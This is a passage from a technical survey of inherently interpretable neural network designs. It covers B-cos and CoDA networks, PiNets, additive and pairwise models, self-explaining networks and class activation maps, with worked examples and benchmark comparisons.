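Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, designed a layer whose weights have to resemble the patterns it responds to. Each unit of a CoDA network computes its weights from its input:

w(x) = g(PQx + c),  output = w(x)·x

P and Q are learned matrices, c is a learned vector, and g rescales the result to a length of at most 1. The output equals ‖w(x)‖·‖x‖ times the cosine of the angle between weights and input, so it cannot exceed ‖x‖ and gets close to that limit only when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Training raises the score of the correct class, which pushes the weights in every layer towards patterns typical of that class.

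If PQ were the identity matrix and c were zero, the weights would copy every input and the unit would always respond at full strength. To prevent this, Q compresses the input to a few numbers, so the unit can align with only a few patterns. Böhle and colleagues trained a unit limited to three patterns on noisy copies of three handwritten digits, and it learned the three clean digits.

On CIFAR-10, small CoDA networks reached 92.6% to 93.8% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for a ResNet-56. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a CoDA network with 62 million parameters reached 54.4%, between a ResNet-34 (52.0%) and a ResNet-110 (56.6%). The ResNet figures come from other publications that used different training settings, so the comparisons are rough. On the CoDA networks, the built-in maps located objects better than the post-hoc methods that Böhle and colleagues tried.

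CoDA networks make predictions as fast as a typical ResNet, but they took much longer to train. Böhle and colleagues had no results for the full ImageNet, but their network reached 76.5% accuracy on its first 100 classes.

### The B-cos transform

Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, return to one learned weight vector per neuron and rescale its output according to the alignment:

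B-cos(x; w) = ŵ·x · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1),  with ŵ = w/‖w‖

The engineer chooses B, which must be at least 1. Suppose B = 2 and w = (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. For the input (1, 0), the dot product and the cosine are both 0.6, so the output is 0.36. For the aligned input (0.6, 0.8), the dot product, the cosine and the output are all 1. An ordinary linear neuron would output 0.6 for the first input and 1 for the second.

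The neuron's effective weights are ŵ times the cosine factor, or (0.36, 0.48) for the first input and (0.6, 0.8) for the second. The contributions are therefore (0.36, 0) and (0.36, 0.64), and each pair sums to the neuron's output for that input.

As in a CoDA unit, the output cannot exceed ‖x‖, so training favours weights aligned with the input, and a larger B penalises poor alignment more. Böhle and colleagues illustrate this with two small classification problems that have the same target cluster but different distracting points. A linear classifier's best weights differed greatly between the two problems. With a large B, the weights converged to the same direction in both, so each weight vector acted as a prototype of the target class.

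A large B also makes a network harder to fit, because most inputs are poorly aligned with most weights. Two random vectors with 576 entries, the size of a 3 by 3 window with 64 channels, typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. At B = 2, the neuron then outputs about 4% of what a linear neuron would. Böhle and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different values of B:

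| B | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.2% | 92.6% | 92.4% |

Localisation improved significantly as B increased. A moderate B reduced accuracy only slightly on this task, by 0.3 points when B went from 1 to 2.

### Biases, activations, normalisation and attention

B-cos networks have no internal bias terms, because W(x)·x would leave out any added constant. They also don't need activation functions, because the transform is nonlinear whenever B exceeds 1. The networks in the table nevertheless used MaxOut, which computes two B-cos transforms per neuron and keeps the larger result. This preserves dynamic linearity, because the selected transform is still a matrix multiplication. Without MaxOut, accuracy at B = 2 was 91.5%, close to the 91.2% of a ResNet-20.

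Böhle and colleagues remove the constants from batch normalisation, as in the earlier networks without bias terms. They remove only the learned shift from layer normalisation. It can still subtract the mean of the current input, because that is a linear operation, and dividing by the standard deviation counts as part of the matrix for that input.

Attention is already dynamically linear, since it multiplies the vectors at all positions by a matrix of attention weights. Böhle and colleagues found that B-cos vision transformers worked best when only the output projection of each attention layer was replaced and the computation of the attention weights was left unchanged. These transformers add a learned vector to mark each position in the image, which is a bias, so the pixel contributions no longer account for the whole output. Böhle and colleagues report that this did not harm the explanations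 in their experiments.

B-cos networks also change the input, encoding each pixel as (r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b), because a black pixel would otherwise be zero in every colour channel and could never contribute anything. Each colour value and its complement sum to 1, which lets the first layer partly reproduce a bias, much as the survey answers did in Hesse and colleagues' experiment. The implied baseline of all zeros also no longer corresponds to any image, since black is now (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1).

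### ImageNet accuracy, localisation and training cost

Böhle and colleagues built B-cos versions of VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, ResNeXt, ConvNeXt and vision transformers and trained them from scratch on ImageNet. They report accuracy similar to that of the conventional versions, with the strongest models above 80%. Most of the convolutional networks needed only the standard 90 epochs, which largely solved the training-time problem of CoDA networks. Some models were trained for 600 epochs.

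*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) compares B-cos and ordinary networks trained with the same optimiser, learning rate and number of epochs, but different loss functions. A B-cos ResNet-50 reached 72.2% accuracy, against 70.4% for the ordinary version, while a B-cos DenseNet-121 reached 66.8%, against 67.8%. Each figure comes from a single run. The ordinary ResNet-50 in Geng and colleagues' test reached 75.37%, so these training settings probably did not suit the ordinary ResNet-50. The results are consistent with the two types of network having similar accuracy, but don't show that B-cos networks are better.

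Böhle and colleagues measured localisation with the same kind of grid test as Rao and colleagues, but used three-by-three grids, so a random map scores 1/9. The built-in maps scored higher than the post-hoc methods on every architecture tested, including when the post-hoc methods were applied to conventional networks. For transformers, they used two-by-two grids and applied the network to overlapping windows of the grid, because global attention would otherwise mix information from different photographs. The test measures whether a map highlights the right photograph, but not whether it ranks the pixels within it correctly. Deletion tests measure that ranking, and a later section compares their results across architectures.

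### Language, image generation and graphs

Researchers have also built B-cos language models, which Groß and colleagues describe as competitive with ordinary ones. Language models use the same attention mechanism as vision transformers, so any position vectors they add to the words cause the same incompleteness.

Diffusion models have more such gaps. They generate an image by removing noise in repeated steps, guided by a text prompt. In *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the main network of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with B-cos layers and trained it on 100,000 captioned images of five subjects, such as penguins and bananas. The noisy image and the step number act as biases when one attributes the output to the prompt. Random noise added between steps would be another bias, so Bernold and colleagues used a sampling method that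 adds none.

To measure the effect of omitting the biases, Bernold and colleagues multiplied the linear map by the prompt and compared the result with a generated image. The reconstruction was noticeably darker. To correct this, they used the fact that the network outputs each colour as both r and 1 − r, and divided the reconstructed r by the sum of the two reconstructed values. After this correction, the mean squared error for this image was 0.0045, a typical error of about 7% of the colour range.

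They conclude that the map captures the relevant computation, but the division can hide a large gap between the map's values and the true ones. If the true values are 0.8 and 0.2 and the map recovers only half of each, 0.4 and 0.1, dividing 0.4 by the sum of the recovered values still gives 0.8.

The word scores were plausible. Across the training prompts, "flamingo" received 27.8% of the relevance on average and "a" received 3.0%. When the model failed to draw a shark that the prompt asked for, "shark" scored only 0.18%. Bernold and colleagues acknowledge that the B-cos layers reduced image quality.

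Groß and colleagues apply the B-cos transform to graphs, such as molecules in which atoms are nodes and bonds are links. Their network adds up the values of neighbouring nodes, which is a linear operation, and processes the sums with B-cos layers. This gives the exact contribution of each feature of each node to the output. On graphs where the decisive nodes are known, the built-in explanations matched them better than explanations from Integrated Gradients and two methods designed for graphs, though the network lost a little accuracy. The built-in explanations were also orders of magnitude faster to compute than those from methods that optimise a separate explanation for each graph.

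One of these tests shows a limit of the approach. Its molecules have two halogen atoms on a benzene ring, and their class depends on which halogen it is and on the two atoms' relative positions. Only the links encode position, but links without features receive no score. They affect the result through the matrix W(x), and the explanation attributes their effect to the nodes.

### Chest X-rays

Arya and colleagues tested B-cos networks on two chest X-ray datasets with boxes around the diseased areas. The task was to detect pneumonia in RSNA and 14 findings in VinBigData. They started from pretrained networks converted to B-cos form (a later section covers the conversion) and trained each configuration 15 times.

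The built-in maps had a severe grid pattern, caused by convolutions with a stride of 2, which keep only every second position. If a row of values alternates between 1 and −1, keeping every second value leaves a constant row of 1s, so a fine pattern turns into a false coarse one. This effect, called aliasing, changes both the dot products and the cosines, and therefore W(x). Because the grid is part of the network's computation, removing it requires a different network.

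Both repairs use a stride of 1 and shrink the feature map in a separate step. BlurPool averages neighbouring values before discarding any. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, for example, the alternating row becomes zero. ASAP splits the feature map into frequencies, removes those too high for the smaller map to represent, and converts the rest back. Both repairs removed the visible grid.

The table gives the diagnostic results for ResNet-50. Recall is the share of diseased cases that the network detects. AUROC is the probability that it scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Mean average precision summarises how well it ranks the cases for each finding.

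| Network | Pneumonia: accuracy | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: recall | 14 findings: mean average precision | 14 findings: AUROC | 14 findings: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.5% | 83.3% | 50.6% | 50.6% | 80.8% | 38.6% |
| B-cos | 80.5% | 86.7% | 74.8% | 53.5% | 91.9% | 38.6% |
| B-cos with BlurPool | 79.2% | 87.1% | 79.2% | 47.8% | 87.7% | 37.3% |
| B-cos with ASAP | 79.9% | 87.1% | 77.5% | 47.6% | 87.3% | 37.0% |

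The higher recall on pneumonia that Arya and colleagues emphasise depends on the training settings. These networks were trained with oversampling, which shows the rarer class more often. Without oversampling, recall was 55.6% for the B-cos network and 56.1% for the ordinary one, and accuracy was 84.1% and 83.4%. The B-cos network still had the higher AUROC, at 87.7% against 83.5%, but this advantage disappeared when random shifts, rotations and noise were also removed from the training images. The B-cos networks thus benefited more from varied training images than the ordinary ones did.

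The repairs did not significantly reduce performance on pneumonia compared with the unrepaired B-cos network. On the 14 findings, they lowered ResNet-50's mean average precision by about six points, to below that of the ordinary network.

Arya and colleagues measured localisation in two ways. Precision is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the boxes. To compute overlap, they rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, kept the pixels above 0.5, and divided the area those pixels share with the boxes by the area covered by either. Each cell below gives precision first and overlap second, in percent. Grad-CAM explains the ordinary network, and the other columns give the built-in maps.

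| Task and architecture | Grad-CAM | B-cos | B-cos with BlurPool | B-cos with ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, ResNet-50 | 16.3 / 4.4 | 24.1 / 4.7 | 20.1 / 10.6 | 21.1 / 9.6 |
| Pneumonia, ConvNeXt-base | 15.3 / 18.7 | 18.6 / 1.4 | 20.1 / 2.1 | 21.9 / 2.0 |
| 14 findings, ResNet-50 | 9.4 / 9.2 | 9.4 / 2.3 | 9.0 / 5.4 | 9.9 / 5.2 |
| 14 findings, ConvNeXt-tiny | 14.9 / 17.3 | 12.3 / 2.3 | 14.6 / 4.6 | 11.4 / 2.3 |
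| 14 findings, ConvNeXt-base | 14.1 / 15.6 | 13.2 / 1.6 | 16.2 / 4.6 | 13.4 / 2.8 |
| 14 findings, DenseNet-121 | 5.3 / 9.1 | 6.9 / 1.9 | 7.1 / 4.3 | 7.2 / 3.1 |

The built-in maps had higher precision than Grad-CAM for pneumonia, but results for the 14 findings were mixed. Grad-CAM scored higher on overlap in every case except the pneumonia ResNet-50, often by a wide margin. The overlap measure probably favours coarse maps, because a detailed map with a few very bright pixels has few others above the 0.5 threshold. Even so, the claim that the built-in maps outperform Grad-CAM holds only for some measures and networks.

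The repairs raised overlap in almost every case, though ASAP left the average for ConvNeXt-tiny unchanged at 2.3. On the pneumonia ResNet-50, they also reduced precision by three to four points, so less of the evidence in the cleaner-looking maps fell inside the boxes.

Arya and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to the B-cos networks. On the unrepaired pneumonia ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had higher overlap than the built-in map (17.3 against 4.7) but lower precision (17.6 against 24.1). Grad-CAM may therefore be more useful than the built-in map to a radiologist who wants to know roughly where to look.

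### PiNets

In a B-cos network, the single matrix appears only after one multiplies all the layers together. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that this leaves too much computation between the explanation and the prediction. Their PiNets compute the coefficients first and use them in one final step:

y = a + Σᵢ πᵢ(x)·zᵢ

The features zᵢ are usually the input pixels. An encoder extracts information from the image, a decoder turns that information into one coefficient πᵢ(x) per pixel, and the network multiplies each pixel by its coefficient and adds up the results. The encoder and decoder can contain biases and any activation functions, because they only produce coefficients. Lobet and Chiaromonte call this kind of model pseudo-linear.

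One test of PiNets used synthetic images of squares, circles and triangles, and the task was to detect whether an image contained a triangle. With a poorly chosen decoder, PiNets predicted accurately but produced maps that looked random. When the decoder mirrored the encoder's convolutions, the maps marked the triangles, even though training used only the image labels.

PiNets detected the triangles better than Grad-CAM when Lobet and Chiaromonte did not threshold the maps. When they used the best threshold for each method, which can be found only with the correct maps, a standard PiNet did somewhat worse than Grad-CAM. Averaging ten PiNets, or training them to produce the same map again when given only the highlighted pixels, made their results similar to Grad-CAM's. Adding 25 correct maps to the training data made the thresholded maps almost perfect.

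A second experiment used satellite images of floods. The PiNet was trained only on the total area of water, dry land and missing data in each image, while a standard segmentation network was trained on a label for every pixel. The PiNet's water map had an overlap of 0.256 with the correct map, compared with 0.332 for the segmentation network, and the two were about equal on dry land. This PiNet added up its coefficients without multiplying them by pixel values, so its map shows where it counted water but not which pixel values led to that count.

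### Exact sums and faithful explanations

Böhle and colleagues describe W(x) as a faithful summary of the network's computation. The summary is exact, but exactness alone guarantees very little about whether the contributions reflect the features the function uses. Any function with f(0) = 0 can be written in dynamic linear form by setting wᵢ(x) = f(x)·xᵢ/‖x‖². The contributions then sum to the output, but they divide it according to feature size alone, so a large feature gets a high score even if the function doesn't depend on it. The product x₁·x₂ can be written exactly with either the weights (x₂, 0), which give all the credit to x₁, or (0, x₁), which give it all to x₂.

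The PiNets with random-looking maps are a practical example. Their encoder had already computed the answer, so the decoder only had to produce coefficients with the right sum. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*. They write that, without further constraints, such coefficients may encode spurious correlations or depend on interactions between features, which makes the explanations unstable.

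The matrix is less arbitrary in B-cos networks because it is the product of weights that the layers actually apply. But it includes cosine factors that change with the input, and the explanation treats them as constant, as Golden did with the attention weights of language models. The contributions therefore do not measure the effect of changing a feature.

In a B-cos neuron, a feature's contribution can differ from the drop in output when that feature is set to zero. For example, a neuron with w = (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2 outputs 1 at the input (0.6, 0.8), with contributions of 0.36 and 0.64. Setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by 0.49, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 0.78. In a linear neuron, the drops would equal the contributions.

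A feature can even affect the output and get a score of exactly zero. With w = (0, 1) and the input (1, 1), the dot product is 1 and the cosine is 0.71, so the output is 0.71. The contributions are (0, 0.71), yet setting the first feature to zero raises the output to 1, because the remaining input is perfectly aligned with the weights. In an image, the first feature could be background clutter that lowers the network's confidence, and the built-in map would leave it blank.

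Input×Gradient captures this effect. Doubling the input of a B-cos neuron doubles ‖x‖ and leaves the angle unchanged, so a plain B-cos network is homogeneous. Input×Gradient therefore equals Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline, by the result in the section on bias terms. For this neuron, Input×Gradient gives (−0.35, 1.06), which also sums to 0.71. The network therefore has two different exact explanations, and each takes one backward pass.

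The built-in maps localise better than Input×Gradient on some networks but not others. On the unrepaired pneumonia ResNet-50, they placed 24.1% of their positive attribution inside the radiologists' boxes, compared with 16.1% for Input×Gradient. On ConvNeXt-base, whose layer normalisation breaks the equality with Integrated Gradients, they placed 18.6% inside the boxes, compared with 21.9% for Input×Gradient. These percentages measure agreement with the boxes, not how well a map predicts the effect of changing a pixel.

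An engineer who needs to know how changing a pixel affects the output can change it and run the network again. The network can also be trained so that its coefficients predict the effects of small changes. Self-explaining neural networks, which Ji and colleagues describe as a pioneering design of this type, constrain the coefficients to stay close to the gradient. Böhle and colleagues' 2021 comparison lists such a network at 78.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 15 points below their own. The two networks also differ in architecture and training setup, so the gap does not show how much the constraint itself lowers accuracy.

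## Additive and local networks

In a B-cos network or a PiNet, the contributions sum to the output, but each contribution can depend on every other feature. In an additive network, each term in the sum depends on only one feature or a few, so an engineer can plot and check the terms one at a time. Local networks use the same structure for images, with one term for each small patch.

### Generalised additive models

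A generalised additive model (GAM) has the form

g(p) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where p is the prediction, β is a constant and each fᵢ, called a shape function, is a curve for one feature. The link function g converts the prediction to a scale on which contributions can add up. For a yes-or-no outcome it is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a loan model has β = −2 and an applicant's debt, income and age contribute 1.5, −0.7 and 0.2. The sum is −1, which corresponds to a 27% probability of default. The contributions add up on the log-odds scale, not as percentages.

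In an additive network, the attribution of feature i is exactly fᵢ(xᵢ), the term that the model adds to the sum. Moving feature i to a baseline value x′ᵢ changes the sum by fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ), whatever the other features are. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give this difference. Input×Gradient can still be wrong. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, it gives 18, but the output is 9.

Statisticians first fitted these curves with smooth splines and later with boosted decision trees, as in the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) uses a small neural network for each feature and trains all of them together. Each curve's average over the training data is then subtracted from it, so that a positive score means a higher prediction than average. With few features, all the curves fit on one page, which describes both the whole model and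 any single prediction.

### Exclusive-or and pairwise terms

Exclusive-or takes two binary inputs and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. No additive model can represent it, because every additive function satisfies f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0, as the first section showed, and for exclusive-or the same expression equals −2. The four errors of an additive fit, taken with these signs, therefore sum to −2. The square of a sum of four numbers is at most four times the sum of their squares, so the squared errors sum to at least 1, and the mean squared error is at least 0.25.

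The constant 0.5 is the only additive function that reaches this minimum, with an error of 0.5 at each of the four points. Its two curves are flat, so both features get an attribution of zero, even though the true output depends entirely on them. These attributions describe the model exactly, but the model has learned nothing about how the output depends on the features.

An additive classifier that predicts whether two binary inputs match gets at most three of the four cases right, even with a link function. The additive scores for the two matching cases must have the same sum as those for the two differing cases, so no threshold can separate the pairs.

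One pairwise term removes the error completely, since exclusive-or equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Models that add such terms are known as GA²Ms:

g(p) = β + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The value of fᵢⱼ is the exact joint contribution of features i and j, and one can plot the function as a contour map. Producing one number per feature requires splitting each joint contribution between the two features, for example equally. Networks of Shapley modules, covered in a later section, build such a split into the architecture.

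The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 78 for 13 features to 4,950 for 100, so most implementations select a small set. Pairwise terms also cannot represent three-way interactions. For example, if the output is 1 when an odd number of three binary inputs are on, the best fit with single and pairwise terms is again the constant 0.5.

### Accuracy on tabular data

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared additive and pairwise models on six datasets. The table shows results for four of the datasets. The first three columns give the root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better. The last column gives the AUC, where higher is better, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. NODE-GAM builds its terms from decision trees that a gradient method can train.

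| Model | House prices (RMSE) | Bike hire (RMSE) | Wine quality (RMSE) | Diabetes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.728 | 141.9 | 0.755 | 0.825 |
| EBM, single features | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.698 | 0.829 |
| NODE-GAM, single features | 0.597 | 100.2 | 0.704 | 0.829 |
| BAM, 15 terms | 0.589 | 66.0 | 0.721 | 0.824 |
| NODE-GAM, with pairs | 0.538 | 57.6 | 0.685 | 0.832 |
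| EBM, with pairs | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.667 | 0.831 |

Pairwise terms halved the EBM's error on bike hire. Even a single decision tree, which can represent interactions, did much better than the additive models, with an error of 58.6. This is probably because the effect of the hour depends on whether people are going to work. On the diabetes data, pairwise terms barely helped, and plain logistic regression came within 0.007 of the best model in the table.

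Koike's own model, BAM, addresses a different problem, which is that the pairwise terms of an EBM are exact but their contour maps can be too irregular to check against what experts know. BAM limits each term to a single smooth hump or dip over two features, which it selects during training. With fifteen terms, BAM roughly matched the additive models, and did far better on bike hire, but performed worse than the full pairwise models. The result depends on the random starting point, so Koike trained each model ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error.

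Agarwal and colleagues compared additive models with two unrestricted ones, a deep network and XGBoost (an implementation of boosted trees). They tested the models on predicting deaths in intensive care, financial fraud, house prices and credit scores.

| Model | Intensive care (AUC) | Fraud (AUC) | House prices (RMSE) | Credit scores (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
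| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM, single features | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Deep network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

The additive models almost matched the unrestricted ones on the first two tasks. On house prices, the neural additive model's error was 14% higher than the deep network's. Koike's errors on this dataset for linear regression (0.728) and a single decision tree (0.720) match those of Agarwal and colleagues, so the two studies' other results are roughly comparable. The EBM with pairs had an error of 0.462, lower than the deep network's. The studies tuned their models differently, but the EBM's result suggests that the additive models lost accuracy here mainly because they lacked pairwise terms.

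A systematic review supports the view that additive models usually lose only a modest amount of accuracy. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) collected published comparisons on real tabular data and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and with more features, though this advantage narrowed over time.

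These results do not carry over to images or text. An object can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a model that fits a separate curve to each pixel cannot recognise it. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes additive models as insufficient for complex language tasks.

### Terms that are not unique

An additive model's terms are exact, but another model with different terms may fit the data equally well. Suppose two features are always equal in the training data, such as readings of the same temperature from two sensors. The functions x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 3x₁ − x₂ then make identical predictions on these data, but 2x₁ gives all the credit to the first sensor, and 3x₁ − x₂ gives the second sensor a negative score. Features that are strongly but not perfectly correlated cause a milder version of the problem, because only a few unusual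 cases distinguish the models.

An additive network's curves describe the trained model, but they don't show which inputs matter for the outcome. If two sensors give identical readings in the training data, a model that computes 2x₁ fits as well as one that computes x₁ + x₂, and training again from a different random start could change which one results. The curves correctly show which model one has, and therefore whether it will keep working if the second sensor breaks, as the first model would and the second wouldn't.

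Agarwal and colleagues therefore train several models and plot their curves together with the density of the data. Where the curves diverge, the data do not determine the shape. Comparing curves is useful because equally accurate models can learn different shapes. Ordinary ReLU networks tend to smooth over sudden jumps, so Agarwal and colleagues designed a unit that computes h(x) = f(eʷ(x − b)), where f is an activation function and a small increase in w makes the slope much steeper. On the intensive care data, models with these units learned much more jagged curves than models with standard units, yet both reached an AUC of about 0.829, so accuracy alone could not show whether the jumps were real.

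Pairwise terms add another ambiguity, even when the features are independent, because the same function can be split between single-feature and pairwise terms in more than one way. For example, exclusive-or equals both x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ and 0.5 − 2(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5). At the input (1, 1), the first version assigns 1 to each feature and −2 to the pair. The second has a constant of 0.5 and assigns 0 to each feature and −0.5 to the pair.

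Ji and colleagues describe a condition called pureness that settles this choice. It requires a pairwise term to contain nothing a single-feature term could express. In the example, the pairwise term must average to zero over x₁ for each value of x₂, and over x₂ for each value of x₁. Only the second version meets this requirement when all four inputs are equally common.

With correlated features, the pure terms depend on the data. If 40% of cases are at (0, 0), 40% at (1, 1), and 10% at each of (0, 1) and (1, 0), the constant becomes 0.2 and the pairwise term at (1, 1) becomes −0.2, so the attributions change even though the function is the same. Pureness also does not help with the two sensors, because it separates pairwise terms from single-feature terms but does not separate single-feature terms from each other.

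### xNN and additive index models

A network can represent interactions without pairwise terms if each curve applies to a weighted sum of features. Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, call this design xNN:

f(x) = μ + γ₁h₁(β₁·x) + … + γₖhₖ(βₖ·x)

The first layer of an explainable neural network (xNN) computes k weighted sums of the features. Each sum enters its own small one-input, one-output network, and the last layer adds the results. A neural additive model is the special case in which each weighted sum contains a single feature, as *Adaptive Explainable Neural Networks (AxNNs)* (2020) points out. With enough terms, an xNN can approximate any continuous function. It needs only one term to represent exclusive-or, which equals (x₁ − x₂)² when both inputs are 0 or 1.

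The attribution for each term in an xNN is its exact contribution, γⱼhⱼ(βⱼ·x). If the weighted sum βⱼ·x includes several features, they share this contribution, and the architecture doesn't determine how to divide it among them. For example, the term (x₁ − x₂)² contributes 1 at the input (1, 0), but the weights show only that the term depends on the difference between the features.

Vaughan and colleagues add a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights and terms towards zero. In one simulation, the data contained a linear effect, two squared effects, a product x₃x₄ and an irrelevant feature. The network started with 20 terms and kept five, two of which combined to form the product. Its mean squared error was 0.0028, close to the minimum of 0.0025 set by the noise. Plotting the effect of x₃ with the other features at zero gave a flat line, because x₃x₄ is zero whenever x₄ is zero. Users therefore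 need plots of the terms as well as the features.

The terms of an xNN can also be ambiguous. The two terms for a product come from the identity

xy = c(ax + by)² − c(ax − by)², with c = 1/(4ab)

which holds for any non-zero a and b. The weights (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) thus describe the same function. Vaughan and colleagues tested the design only on simulated data, which is enough to show that it can recover a known structure but says little about its accuracy on real tasks.

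Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) stack several additive layers, with a learned curve on every connection. Each curve is easy to plot, but the curves after the first layer take inputs that mix many features, so the network has no separate term for each feature. Gao and colleagues cite evidence that KANs often need more computation, train less stably and perform worse than ordinary dense networks as they grow.

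### Self-explaining networks

A self-explaining network keeps the form of a linear model but lets the coefficients vary with the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, write it as

f(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)·hₖ(x)

The hᵢ are either the input features or a few learned concepts, such as a type of pen stroke in handwritten digits. The user sees each concept as a set of training images that strongly activate it. The attribution of concept i is θᵢ(x)·hᵢ(x), and these products sum exactly to the output.

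As the section on dynamic linear networks explained, such coefficients can be almost arbitrary. Exclusive-or, for example, equals (1 − x₂)·x₁ + (1 − x₁)·x₂. At (1, 1), both coefficients are zero, so both features get a score of zero, although switching off either one changes the output from 0 to 1. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discourage this with a penalty on the difference between the coefficients and the true slopes:

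‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the concepts with respect to the input. If the concepts are the features themselves, the penalty compares θ(x) directly with the gradient. In the exclusive-or example, the gradient at (1, 1) is (−1, −1) and θ is (0, 0), so the penalty is √2.

The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on simple tasks. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting. On criminal records from the COMPAS dataset, a self-explaining network reached 82.0%, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression. A moderate penalty sometimes improved accuracy. Without the penalty, explanations varied widely between almost identical inputs, including two defendants who differed only in recorded race.

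Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also measured faithfulness by setting one coefficient to zero and recording the drop in the predicted probability. In their model, this removes exactly the term θᵢ(x)·hᵢ(x) from the sum, so a good result is largely guaranteed. Changing the feature itself would be a harder test, because all the other coefficients can depend on it.

An explanation can change even when its coefficients are stable, because the concepts can change. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) altered a handwritten 9 so that its concepts resembled those of a 2, while the network still predicted 9 and the coefficients hardly changed. A second model, which compares images with learned prototypes, had the same weakness even though its coefficients are constant. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3, a large amount if pixel values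 run from 0 to 1, so these attacks do not show that tiny changes are enough.

Zheng and colleagues suggest training on altered images or limiting how fast the concepts can change. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) provides some evidence for the second remedy. It tested networks whose output can never change by more than the input does, and found their explanations much more stable than those of standard networks. However, these were ordinary classifiers with post-hoc explanations, not self-explaining networks.

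Another drawback of learned concepts is that mapping them back to the input is usually inexact. The sum is exact for the concepts, but users often want to know which parts of the input mattered. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) proposes this inexact mapping as a reason why the faithfulness of self-explaining graph networks varied so much between datasets. Its results are preliminary, but they are a reason not to assume that a built-in explanation is faithful at every level.

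The Backpack language model has a similar structure. It stores several fixed vectors for each word, one for each sense. To predict the next word, the network computes a non-negative weight for each vector from the context and adds up the weighted vectors. The contribution of each sense is explicit, but the computation of the weights is as hard to follow as in any other transformer.

### The pooling head behind class activation maps

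An image classifier's score can be a sum of terms for regions instead of pixels. Class activation mapping (derived in the first section) divides the class score exactly among the positions of the last feature maps. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for networks that end in an average over each feature map and one linear layer. Adding a dense layer with a ReLU would make this division inexact, because the ReLU's effect depends on all the positions together.

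A single linear layer on all positions of all maps would also give exact contributions without averaging. But with 1,024 maps of 14 by 14 positions and 1,000 classes, it would need about 200 million weights, compared with about one million for the averaging version.

Besides the VGG-16 network from the first section, Zhou and colleagues adapted two other classifiers for class activation mapping. The share of wrong top predictions on ImageNet rose from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers to the adapted AlexNet reduced its error to 44.9%.

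GoogLeNet's extra 3.1 points of classification error came from making its maps finer, not from making attribution exact. The original GoogLeNet already ends in an average and one linear layer, so class activation mapping works on it without any change. Its maps have only 7 by 7 positions, so Zhou and colleagues removed several convolutional layers to get 14 by 14, which reduced the error in locating objects from 60.1% to 56.4%. ResNets also end in an average and one linear layer, so this restriction doesn't reduce their accuracy.

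### BagNets

In most classifiers, each position of the last feature map depends on a large part of the image, often all of it. A class activation map therefore shows where the evidence is in the feature map, which may differ from where it came from in the image. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, solve this by restricting the receptive field, the area of the image that can affect one position.

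BagNets are ResNet-50 networks in which 1 by 1 convolutions replace most of the 3 by 3 ones. A 3 by 3 convolution enlarges the receptive field because it combines neighbouring positions, while a 1 by 1 convolution leaves it unchanged. The final receptive field is a patch of 9, 17 or 33 pixels on each side. The network computes 2,048 features for each patch, uses a linear layer to turn them into evidence for each class, and averages the evidence over all patches.

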